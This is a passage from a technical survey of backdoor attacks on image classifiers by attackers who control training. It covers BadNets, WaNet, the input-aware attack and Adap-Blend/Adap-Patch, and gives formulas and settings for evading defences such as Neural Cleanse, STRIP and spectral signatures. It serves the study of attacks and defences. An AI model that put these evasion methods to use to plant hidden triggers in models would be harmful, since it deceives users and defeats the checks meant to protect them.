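# Backdoor attacks by an adversary who controls training: noise modes, loss terms and other learning algorithms

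## What an attacker who controls training can do

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model while someone is building it. The backdoored model handles ordinary inputs as a sound model would and misbehaves only when an input carries a trigger, a change that the attacker has chosen: a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face, a noise pattern in a recording. Research on such attacks against deep neural networks began in 2017, and most of it concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The danger comes from the way people obtain these networks. Training a large one can take weeks of computing on many processors, so users often pay a cloud company to do it, or download a network that a stranger has trained. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite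 an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from a third party. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they fix what the network computes.)

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the problem its standard form. A user sends a trainer some training data and a network design, and the trainer returns weights. The user then tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. A backdoored network can pass because those images contain no trigger. An attacker would ideally add a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first, but the user has fixed the design and would notice. The attacker therefore has to find weights that make the one network both classify ordinary images accurately and respond to the trigger.

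Gu and colleagues found such weights by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training set, then training as usual. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. In one version, they relabelled every triggered digit *i* as *i* + 1. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data, and gave more than 99% of triggered digits the attacker's label. They also tested American traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and the networks misclassified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. To check that the attack worked outside the dataset, they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

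### The definition and the two scores

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and T for the operation that adds the trigger. Let c be the attacker's rule for turning correct labels into wrong ones. A perfect backdoored model satisfies two conditions:

f(x) = y for clean inputs, and f(T(x)) = c(y) for triggered ones.

In an all-to-one attack, c(y) is the same target label t for every y, so the model identifies everyone who wears the glasses as the same person. In an all-to-all attack, c(y) depends on the true class y, as in the digit example, where c(y) = y + 1 and 9 wraps round to 0. In other attacks, the trigger works only on some source classes. Gu and colleagues defined a backdoor slightly more broadly, by comparison with an honestly trained model, so their definition also includes untargeted attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

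Real models meet the two conditions only approximately, so researchers report how closely with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images of the target class from the attack success rate. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a harmless network that ignored the trigger would score about 10% by correctly classifying the images that already belonged to the target class. Neither percentage measures how hard the backdoor is to find, so a model can score close to 100% on both and still be caught by the first defence anyone tries.

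### Three kinds of attacker

What an attacker can do depends on their role in making the model. A data supplier has the weakest position. In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training examples, and perhaps their labels, while somebody honest runs the training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) considers malicious data curators and crowd workers. An outsider can also leave doctored images on the web and wait for a trainer to collect them. The honest trainer may look through the data, and a stop sign labelled as a speed limit would be easy to spot and hard to explain, so the doctored examples need to be few and inconspicuous.

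In a training-controlled attack, the attacker is the trainer, who could be a cloud provider or anyone who publishes a model for download. The trainer chooses the data, the loss and the training procedure, and delivers only the trained model. Nobody else needs to see the training set, so the trainer can mislabel as much of it as the attack requires. Wang, Yao and colleagues rebuilt the BadNets attack for their tests in *Neural Cleanse* and put the trigger on 10% to 20% of the training examples.

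Other attackers edit the weights after training has finished. Anyone who handles the file on its way to the user could do this. For example, Wang and colleagues describe someone who modifies a public model and posts it online as an improved version. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the category to hardware, where an attacker flips individual bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Checking the training data is useless against these attacks because the data may be entirely clean.

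The three overlap. Gu and colleagues allowed their trainer to set weights by hand, and they did so in one experiment. In it, a user downloads a backdoored network for American signs and retrains its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. Without hand edits, the backdoor partly survived retraining. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for an equivalent network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the American network that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the user received the network. This strengthened the backdoor, cutting the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

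BadNets describes an attack by a dishonest trainer, but its basic recipe changes only the data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, therefore lists it under data poisoning. The training-controlled category in *BackdoorBench* covers methods such as WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, in which the attacker also interferes with the training process.

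### The training objective

An honest trainer looks for the weights that minimise a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions move away from the correct labels. Guo and colleagues show that poisoning divides the loss into two sums, one over clean examples and one over poisoned ones. An attacker who runs the training can add a third part. In general form, the attacker chooses the weights that minimise

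Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), c(y)) + λ · R

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example. The first sum keeps clean accuracy high, and the second teaches the model the backdoor. R is a regularisation term that penalises whatever trace of the backdoor the attacker wants to suppress, and λ sets its weight relative to the two sums. For a data poisoner, λ is zero. They can add examples to the second sum, but the victim chooses ℓ and runs the minimisation.

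A trainer can influence this formula in three ways. The most basic is to choose the examples and labels in each batch, the small group of examples used for one training step. BadNets did this in the simplest way. Gu and colleagues found on the digits that a larger share of triggered examples lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones, and that a share of 10% was already enough for the attack to succeed. A trainer can also mix in images that have a slightly wrong trigger and their correct label, so that the network learns to react only to the exact trigger.

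The attacker can also change the loss. R can penalise any measurable difference between triggered and clean inputs, provided the attacker can express it in a form that training can reduce. The attacker does not have to keep T fixed either. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who controls both the data and the training process can learn the trigger and the weights together, producing a trigger suited to that particular network.

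Finally, the attacker can change the learning algorithm. This can be as simple as adjusting its settings. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size before the training error would converge, which an attacker who could only poison the data could not have done. The attacker can also replace ordinary classification with contrastive, self-supervised or reinforcement learning. The formula then needs rewriting, because there may be no label y for the trigger to override. An encoder returns a vector of features, and an agent trained by rewards returns an action, so the attacker has to specify a wrong vector or a wrong action instead.

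### Five early defences

A user who receives a finished model can still try to defend against a backdoor, using the model, some clean test images, and the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning need nothing else. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also need the poisoned training set, which a dishonest trainer can withhold; Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, call it extremely unlikely that one would provide it. Later defences inspect the model's weights, and another line of work checks the training run instead of the model. Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen methods for removing backdoors in 122,236 experiments and found that most of the recent ones did not substantially improve on two seminal approaches.

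Neural Cleanse works by trigger inversion: it searches for the smallest change that sends every input to one label. For a candidate label t, Wang and colleagues optimise a pattern and a mask, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. They minimise the classification loss towards t plus a multiple of the mask's total size, and tune that multiple so that over 99% of clean images end up at t. They repeat this for every label. If one label is the target of a backdoor, its mask should be unusually small, since the attacker has already built a short cut to it. To decide what counts as unusual, they take the median mask size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a label from that median. The anomaly index of a label is

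|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and an index above 2, on the small side, marks the label as infected. Suppose the median is 60 and the MAD is 10: a label with a mask of size 15 then has an index of about 3.0. The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of a normal distribution, where a value above 2 has a better than 95% chance of being an outlier. All six backdoored models in their tests scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2, although in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels the method also flagged 23 innocent labels. The search relies on the trigger being small and on its working for nearly every input. An all-to-all backdoor fits badly, because there the same trigger sends different classes to different labels.

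STRIP checks inputs for triggers while the model is in use. Gao and colleagues blend each incoming image with, say, a hundred clean ones. The predicted labels should vary across the blends if the image is ordinary, but a strong trigger survives blending and keeps the label the same. They measure this variation as Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over the predicted class probabilities, averaged over the blends, and reject inputs whose entropy is too low. The user sets the threshold from clean data alone, by fitting a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and cutting off, for example, the lowest 1%. At that setting, STRIP missed no triggered images in the tests on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or German traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain source classes.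 They also considered an attacker who manipulates the entropy, and reported that STRIP still worked. However, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes two regularisation terms that made the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.97% to 95.16%.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to remove a backdoor without first establishing that there is one. It targets neurons that fire only for the trigger. The user runs clean inputs through the network, deletes the neurons that activate least, and stops when accuracy begins to fall. The user then briefly trains the network further on clean data. Liu and colleagues added this second step because an attacker who controls training can defeat pruning alone. The attacker prunes the least active neurons in advance, trains the backdoor into those that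 remain, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys for the user to delete. Further training counters this because the backdoor now sits in neurons that clean inputs activate, so training on clean data changes them. On a speech-recognition network, the full procedure cut the attack success rate from 77% to 2% for the ordinary attack and from 78% to zero for the one with decoys. On traffic signs, where any misclassification counted as a success, the rates after the defence were 29% and 37% respectively. Liu and colleagues offer no guarantee against an attacker who finds weights from which further training never leads away from the backdoor.

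The two methods that need the training set were designed for a different situation, in which the user trains the model on data from a doubtful source. Chen and colleagues state that their adversary cannot manipulate the training process or the final model. Someone who outsources training may own the original data, but that copy doesn't help, because it lacks the triggered images the trainer added. A researcher who tests a training-controlled attack against either method therefore has to supply the poisoned examples. If the attack evades detection, that is evidence that clean and triggered images look alike inside the network, but it is little evidence of what a real victim could have checked.

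*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced spectral signatures, the traces that poisoned examples leave in a network's latent representation, which is the vector of activations that a hidden layer produces for an input. The user trains a network on the suspect data, collects these vectors for all examples with a given label, and subtracts their mean. Singular value decomposition then yields the direction v along which the vectors vary most. Each example gets the score ((R(x) − mean) · v)², where R(x) is its vector. The user removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples they think possible, and trains again from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images among the 5,000 of one class were enough to plant a backdoor, and the method often removed all of them. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates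 poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the means of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. An attacker who controls training can add a loss term that pulls the two means together, so that the guarantee no longer applies. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

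Activation clustering uses the same kind of vectors, taken from the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues reduce them to a few dimensions and divide the examples of each label into two clusters. The network assigns a triggered image to the target label because it detects the trigger and some features of the original class, but it recognises a genuine member by the target class's own features, so the two kinds should form separate clusters. In their tests, over 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones. However, the algorithm returns two clusters even for clean data, so the user has to judge whether the split is meaningful. Clean classes tended to divide into roughly equal halves, so a small, well-separated cluster is suspicious. To check further, the user can train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images.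 If it assigns most of them to another class, the attacker probably took them from that class.

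## WaNet and the input-aware attack: training the network to ignore near-triggers

Neural Cleanse depends on one small change working on every image. An attacker who runs the training can make such a change much harder to find by narrowing the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. WaNet and the input-aware attack do this by adding training images that carry a wrong trigger and keep their correct label.

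### The input-aware attack

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, argued that the fixed trigger was the weak point of earlier attacks, because a defender can reconstruct it from clean images and confirm the result on others. They replaced it with a generator, a second network g that takes an image x and produces a trigger for that image. The trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m, like the ones Neural Cleanse searches for, and the attacker blends it into the image pixel by pixel:

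B(x, g(x)) = x · (1 − m) + p · m

A generator alone is not enough, since the classifier might learn to accept any generated trigger on any image. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a cross-trigger mode. They take an image x, generate a trigger for a different image x′, put that trigger on x and keep the correct label y of x. During training, a random draw assigns each image to one of three modes. The classification loss is the sum, over all images, of

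- ℓ(f(B(x, g(x))), t) with probability ρ_b (attack mode),
- ℓ(f(B(x, g(x′))), y) with probability ρ_c (cross-trigger mode),
- ℓ(f(x), y) with probability 1 − ρ_b − ρ_c (clean mode).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Nguyen and Tran set both probabilities to 0.1, so out of 100 images about 10 carry their own trigger, 10 carry another image's trigger and 80 are clean.

The second formula is the diversity loss, which stops the triggers from becoming identical:

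‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The diversity loss divides the distance between two images by the distance between their triggers. If the images are 10 units apart and the triggers 2, the loss is 5. If the triggers are only 0.1 apart, it is 100. The attacker trains the classifier and the pattern generator together to minimise the classification loss plus λ times the diversity loss, with λ = 1. Nguyen and Tran trained the part that produces the mask beforehand and then froze it. The classifier f does not appear in the diversity loss, so this term affects only the generator. The classifier learns from ordinary cross-entropy on altered images.

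On CIFAR-10, the backdoored classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.65% and an attack success rate of 99.32%. Nguyen and Tran also measured how often a classifier returned the correct label for an image with another image's trigger. This cross-trigger accuracy was 88.16% on CIFAR-10, 95.25% on the MNIST digits and 96.80% on German traffic signs. A borrowed trigger therefore still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 6.5 points. Raising the cross-trigger probability ρ_c from 0.025 to 0.5 increased cross-trigger accuracy from 80% to 93%.

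"Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack" also reports results without the cross-trigger mode, without the diversity loss, and without either. Without the cross-trigger mode, clean accuracy and the attack success rate stayed the same, but accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger fell to about 10%, because one image's trigger worked on all the others. Neural Cleanse also detected this model, with an anomaly index of 9.43, far above the threshold. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. Attack mode and cross-trigger mode then assigned different labels to the same input, so training failed and all three accuracies stayed at 10%. Without either, training worked but produced an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

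The full attack evaded the three defenses that examine or modify a trained model or check its inputs. Neural Cleanse found no unusually small pattern, because no single pattern triggers the backdoor on all images. STRIP blends each input with other images, which changes the content that the trigger has to match, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. Clean accuracy never rose substantially above the attack success rate, no matter how many neurons Nguyen and Tran removed with Fine-Pruning.

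They also tried blurring the images. The stronger of their two filters cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35.24% but left the attack success rate at 99.67%. In the all-to-all version, clean accuracy and attack success both dropped to about 35%, presumably because the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next class.

The attacker has to run the generator on every image they want misclassified. Nguyen and Tran concede that the patterns look unnatural, so a person who sees the image may notice them even if software does not.

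### How WaNet warps an image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) addressed this second problem by using a slight warp as the trigger instead of an added pattern. The warp shifts the image's existing content by small amounts, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly. Nguyen and Tran reasoned that people are good at spotting something that does not belong in a picture but poor at noticing small geometric distortions. The attacker makes one warp and uses it on every image, in three steps.

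The first step is the control grid. The attacker lays k × k points evenly over the image and gives each a random shift, with a horizontal and a vertical part drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Dividing all these numbers by their mean absolute value and multiplying by a strength s gives the grid of shifts P:

P = s · A / mean(|A|)

where A holds the random numbers. The division makes the average size of a shift equal to s whatever the draw. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 16 points and 32 numbers define the entire trigger.

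Bicubic interpolation then upsamples the 16 shifts to every pixel by fitting a smooth surface through the grid of values. Neighbouring pixels therefore move by nearly the same amount, which keeps the picture looking natural.

The last step, clipping, limits the shifts so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image. Otherwise, suspicious black areas could appear at the edges.

The result is the warping field M. For each pixel of the new image, M specifies where in the old image to fetch the colour. That place usually lies between pixels, so the software mixes the colours of the nearest ones. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75. But when k or s was too small, warped images looked so similar to clean ones that the network treated the false labels as random errors, and the attack success rate fell.

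### The three modes

Write W(x, M) for the image x after the warp. As in the input-aware attack, a random draw decides what happens to each training pair (x, y):

- clean mode, with probability 1 − ρ_a − ρ_n: (x, y) stays as it is;
- attack mode, with probability ρ_a: (x, y) becomes (W(x, M), c(y));
- noise mode, with probability ρ_n: (x, y) becomes (W(x, M + noise), y).

In noise mode, the attacker adds a fresh random shift to M at every pixel, warps the image with the result and keeps the correct label. Nguyen and Tran describe this noise as Gaussian, but in their equation it is uniform between −1 and 1. The idea is the same either way, but anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one, and Gaussian noise occasionally produces shifts much larger than the uniform limit.

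WaNet sets ρ_a to 0.1 and ρ_n to 0.2. In a batch of 100 images, about 10 plant the backdoor by pairing the exact warp M with the target label. Another 20 carry a disturbed version of M and keep their correct labels, and the remaining 70 are clean and correctly labeled.

The researchers tested the trained networks in each mode on four datasets. The only new one here is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided it into eight classes according to whether the person wears heavy makeup, is smiling and has a slightly open mouth.

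| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy in noise mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| German traffic signs | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

For clean accuracy on CelebA, their text gives 79.77% instead. The networks separated the exact warp from the disturbed one almost perfectly, although both look nearly the same as the original to a person. The choice of warp mattered little, as eight CIFAR-10 models with eight random fields averaged a 99.40% attack success rate, with a spread of 0.21 points. The all-to-all version was somewhat weaker, with attack success rates from 78.58% on CelebA to 98.31% on traffic signs. The attack also worked on photographs of a screen. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images and photographed them with a phone, the network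 classified 98% of the clean ones correctly and gave 96% of the warped ones the target label.

The WaNet paper tested whether people could see the warp. After explaining how the attack worked, the researchers showed 40 people 25 traffic-sign images and a triggered copy of each, and asked them to judge which of the 50 were genuine. Participants misjudged 28.0% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for each of four older kinds of trigger. WaNet's warp is clearly harder to see, but the paper's full title goes too far in calling it "imperceptible". Guessing would have produced 50% mistakes, and these participants caught 61.4% of the warped signs. Some had noticed that a round sign was not quite round, or that a straight edge curved slightly.

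### What the noise mode removes

Nguyen and Tran also trained WaNet without the noise mode. The two usual scores, clean accuracy and attack success rate, were similar with and without it, but Neural Cleanse distinguished the two versions. To make a clean CIFAR-10 model predict "airplane", Neural Cleanse needed a large pattern shaped roughly like an aeroplane. For the backdoored model trained without the noise mode, a few scattered points were enough, and the model failed the test. With the noise mode, the pattern again looked like the clean model's, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the anomaly index was even lower than for clean models.

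The researchers concluded that without the noise mode, the network had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. One likely source of these artefacts is resampling, which takes colours from between pixels and so slightly blurs fine detail, whatever the warp. A network can fit the training data just by detecting such traces, and a few altered pixels can apparently imitate them.

The batch of 100 shows why correctly labelled near-triggers remove this shortcut. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the network follows the rule "if the image has been resampled, return the target label". Without the noise mode, the batch contains 10 resampled images, all with the target label, and the rule is always right. The noise mode adds 20 resampled images with their correct labels. About 2 of these belong to the target class, so the rule is wrong for the other 18. Each wrong answer raises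 the loss, so training pushes the network away from the rule and towards something that distinguishes M from its disturbed versions. Both blur the image, so the network has to respond to how the content has moved. Neural Cleanse only tries patterns pasted over fixed pixels, and these cannot easily reproduce a movement that changes the pixels differently in every image.

The noise-mode scores do not prove that only M triggers the backdoor. M is smooth and the added noise is jagged, so a network that reacted to any smooth warp and ignored jagged ones could score just as well.

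WaNet also passed STRIP, Fine-Pruning and a spectral signatures test in the original experiments. But *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) later retested it against pruning defences, which cut its attack success rate from 99.37% to 2.59% on average.

### Whether the attacker needs to control training

Wu and colleagues label both attacks training-controlled, which matches the total control that Nguyen and Tran assume. Yet the noise mode changes only the examples and labels. The loss, training schedule and network are the same as an honest trainer would use, so in principle a data poisoner could prepare the three kinds of image in advance.

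*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) makes this observation and tests it by applying WaNet to a fixed CIFAR-10 training set, with 5% of the images in attack mode and a noise rate of 20%, and then training a network in the standard way. The attack success rate was 98.64%. A repair procedure based on Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it, lowered this only to 98.52%, although it cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 2.33%. WaNet therefore still worked and still resisted trigger inversion when the adversary did not control training. Researchers now often treat WaNet as ordinary data poisoning. For example, *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) includes it among three poisoning attacks in which the model is "trained as usual".

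On larger photographs, from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a 4 × 4 control grid gave an attack success rate of only 6.87%, even at double the usual strength. The rate reached 96.22% with a 224 × 224 grid, which has one point for every pixel. Adding the noise mode with that grid cut the rate to 31.72%, so *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* leaves the noise mode out on ImageNet. The rate probably fell because a field with a separate random shift for each pixel is already jagged, and adding more jagged noise produces something the network can hardly distinguish from the trigger. The repair based on Neural Cleanse failed here too, leaving the rate at 99.32%, even though there was no noise mode to hide the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran measured the noise mode's benefit with smooth warps on small images, and it may not carry over to every warp.

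### Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

Data poisoners also have their own version of the idea. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat defences that look for two clusters in the latent representation, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering. They suspected that these clusters form because the network learns a strong signal for the trigger that overrides everything else in the image. To weaken that signal, they put the trigger on a set of training images, but each image keeps its correct label with probability η, the conservatism ratio, and receives the target label otherwise. They call the triggered images that keep their correct labels regularisation samples.

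Unlike WaNet's near-triggers, the triggers on these correctly labelled images come from the same random procedure as those on the mislabelled images, so the trigger alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. The network can fit both groups only by combining the trigger with other features of each image, which should mix triggered and clean images together in the latent representation.

| Attack | What the correctly labelled images carry | Mislabelled to correctly labelled |
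|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | the trigger made for another image | 1 : 1 |
| WaNet | the attacker's warp plus random noise | 1 : 2 |
| Adap-Blend | a random half of a faint trigger image | 1 : 1 |
| Adap-Patch | one of four faint patches | 1 : 2 |

Contradictory labels also weaken the attack, and Qi and colleagues compensate by using a stronger trigger after training than during it. In Adap-Blend, the trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image. They cut the picture into 16 pieces and blend a random half of the pieces into each training image at 15% opacity. To activate the backdoor, they use the entire picture at 20% opacity. In Adap-Patch, each training image gets one of four semi-transparent patches, and the attacker later uses two of them at full opacity.

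Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch each mislabelled 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and added 150 and 300 regularisation samples respectively. Their attack success rates were 76.5% and 97.5%. Activation clustering removed none of the mislabelled images, and spectral signatures removed 13.3% and 10.0%, compared with 98.0% for BadNets. SPECTRE, a later and stronger defence of the same family, removed at least 96% of the mislabelled images for each of the six older attacks tested, but only 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch.

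Both the regularisation samples and the change of trigger after training mattered. Without regularisation samples, Adap-Blend's attack success rate rose to 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the mislabelled images. With regularisation samples but the same trigger in training and afterwards, the success rate fell to 52.1% and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the mislabelled images. When Qi and colleagues used 450 regularisation samples instead of 150, the success rate dropped to 56.5%.

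The method hides the backdoor from clustering but, unlike WaNet's noise mode, does not hide it from trigger inversion. A repair based on Neural Cleanse cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, almost as low as BadNets. Adap-Blend stayed at 72.4%, but the plain blending attack also remained high, at 87.5%, which suggests that the large, faint trigger was responsible and not the correct labels. The difference between WaNet and Adap-Patch makes sense because WaNet's noise mode penalizes the network for reacting to a simple substitute for the trigger, while Adap-Patch penalizes it for reacting too strongly to a faint patch. With Adap-Patch, Neural Cleanse can still find a small opaque patch that sends every image to the target label.

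The adaptive attacks are also fragile. On German traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 43.0% of the mislabelled images for Adap-Blend and 74.4% for Adap-Patch. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten attacks under common conditions. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images with CIFAR-10 but on only 2.98% with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A higher poisoning rate did not reliably help. At 5%, Adap-Patch's success on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%, while WaNet reached 98.5%. However, the adaptive attacks tended to keep triggered and clean images close together in the network's latent representation, whereas WaNet changed the activations of the last convolutional layer more than twice as much as BadNets did, even though WaNet's trigger is far harder to see.

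### What control of training adds

The most direct gain from controlling training is that the trainer can redraw an image's mode each time it comes up. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, point out that a fixed dataset contains each image in only one version, clean or triggered. In the original WaNet, an image has a 10% chance of entering attack mode in each pass through the data, so the chance that it never does so in 100 passes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The network therefore sees practically every image both with and without the trigger, and only the trigger can explain the change of label.

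Huang and colleagues measured what a poisoner can do without this, using a harder version of WaNet with a different warp for each target label. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 5.62% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of 1% and on 90.32% at 10%. Simple patches, one for each label, reached 94.71% at 1%. These results show that warps need far more poisoned examples than patches when the dataset is fixed. They do not isolate the effect of redrawing, because the network also had to learn ten warps instead of one. With a single warp, Qi and colleagues still needed a poisoning rate of 2% to plant WaNet by poisoning alone, compared with 0.3% for most of their other attacks.

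Qi and colleagues also found that the poisoned images formed visible clusters in the latent representation, whereas Nguyen and Tran had reported that spectral signatures could not separate WaNet's triggered images from clean ones at all. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from control of training, because the methods of analysis also differed. Spectral signatures use a single direction, while Qi and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the vectors. Tajalli and colleagues observed that WaNet's triggered images split into groups according to their original class, and several scattered groups could easily overlap along one direction but still be distinct on a map.

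An adversary who controls training can also alter more images than a poisoner can, since nobody else inspects the data. With its settings, WaNet alters 30% of the images in every pass, about 15,000 on CIFAR-10, whereas Adap-Patch alters 450 in total. To use the fixed-dataset version of WaNet that succeeded on CIFAR-10, a poisoner would still have to alter about a quarter of the training set.

The trainer can also check the result before handing it over and, if the attack fails, change the warp and start again. A poisoner usually has one attempt, on a network that someone else chooses. This matters for WaNet because its success depends on both its settings and the network. It failed on the larger photographs until a search found a grid that worked. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, WaNet succeeded on 98.5% of triggered images with a standard convolutional network but on 22.12%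 with a small vision transformer, while BadNets reached 100% on both.

In the input-aware attack, control of training lets the generator and the classifier adapt to each other, but the attack does not always need this. Qi and colleagues planted a version of it with 150 mislabelled images and reached an attack success rate of 97.5%, though the SPECTRE defence then removed 99.8% of those images. Joint training appears to matter more when the attacker wants to choose the target label freely. Marksman is an attack of this kind, and it normally requires control of the whole training process. When Huang and colleagues used its trained generator only to poison a dataset, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on 37.52% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

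In all these attacks, the classifier still minimises an ordinary classification loss, and the attacker influences its latent representation only through the choice of training examples. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach leaves a measurable difference between the latent representations of triggered and clean images, although the two are much closer together than in earlier poisoning attacks. In the attacks they cite as having made the two groups completely indistinguishable, the attacker controls the training process and includes that goal in the loss.

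## Adversarial embedding, the Wasserstein backdoor and blind backdoors: extra terms in the loss

An attacker who controls training can add the difference between triggered and clean images to the loss as the regularisation term R, so that training reduces it. But the attacker has to guess what a defender will examine in order to choose which difference to measure. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every defence must make an assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. A term that violates one defence's assumption may still leave other defences' assumptions intact.

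### Why triggered images stand apart

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, start from the observation behind activation clustering. A triggered image keeps the features of its original class, so its latent representation differs from that of a clean image of the target class. Ordinary training does nothing to make the two representations alike, because the final layer only needs both to fall on the same side of a boundary.

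Defenders usually look for this difference in the last hidden layer, which holds the network's most abstract features. To remove it, Tan and Shokri add a penalty to the training loss:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · L_rep(z(x))

Here z(x) is the latent representation of x, and y is the label the attacker wants, which is the correct label for clean images and the target label for triggered ones. The paper tests one penalty designed against a single known defence and another that is more general.

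### Shrinking the activations that a defender would prune

The known defence is a pruning procedure that Wang and colleagues built on Neural Cleanse. Once the defender has reconstructed a trigger, they run images with and without it through the network and compute each neuron's average activation on each set. They then delete neurons, starting with those whose two averages differ most, until the trigger stops working.

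An attacker who expects this can run the procedure first. Tan and Shokri trained an ordinary backdoored model, pruned it until its accuracy had fallen by 8%, and noted which neurons had gone. They then trained the unpruned model further, towards a new set of activations:

- k times the old activation, for the neurons on the list;
- the old activation, for all other neurons.

The penalty L_rep is the mean squared error between the actual activations and these targets, with k at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean images and 5.2 on triggered ones. With k = 10⁻⁵, the difference falls from 5 to 0.00005, and the neuron drops to the end of the defender's list. A much fainter signal still passes through it, and the weights in the next layer can grow to compensate.

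Tan and Shokri tested pruning on German traffic signs with a DenseNet network, and gave the defender the exact trigger. Pruning removed the ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. After the extra training, pruning deleted useful neurons instead. Accuracy collapsed, and the attack success rate rose because the backdoor signal made up a growing share of what was left.

The evidence covers only two of the four combinations of network and dataset, though, because pruning had already failed against the ordinary backdoor in the other two. The trick also depends on the defender ranking neurons by the absolute difference between their two average activations. Multiplying a neuron's activations by k doesn't change the ratio of those averages, so a defender who compared them that way would still see a ratio of 5.2 to 0.2.

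### Training against a discriminator

The general penalty, which Tan and Shokri call adversarial embedding, does not depend on a particular statistic. They add a discriminator D, a small network of three layers that receives a latent vector and estimates the probability that it came from a triggered image. Let B(x) be 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and let L_D be the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. Training the discriminator minimises

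L_D(D(z(x)), B(x))

while training the classifier minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(z(x)), B(x)).

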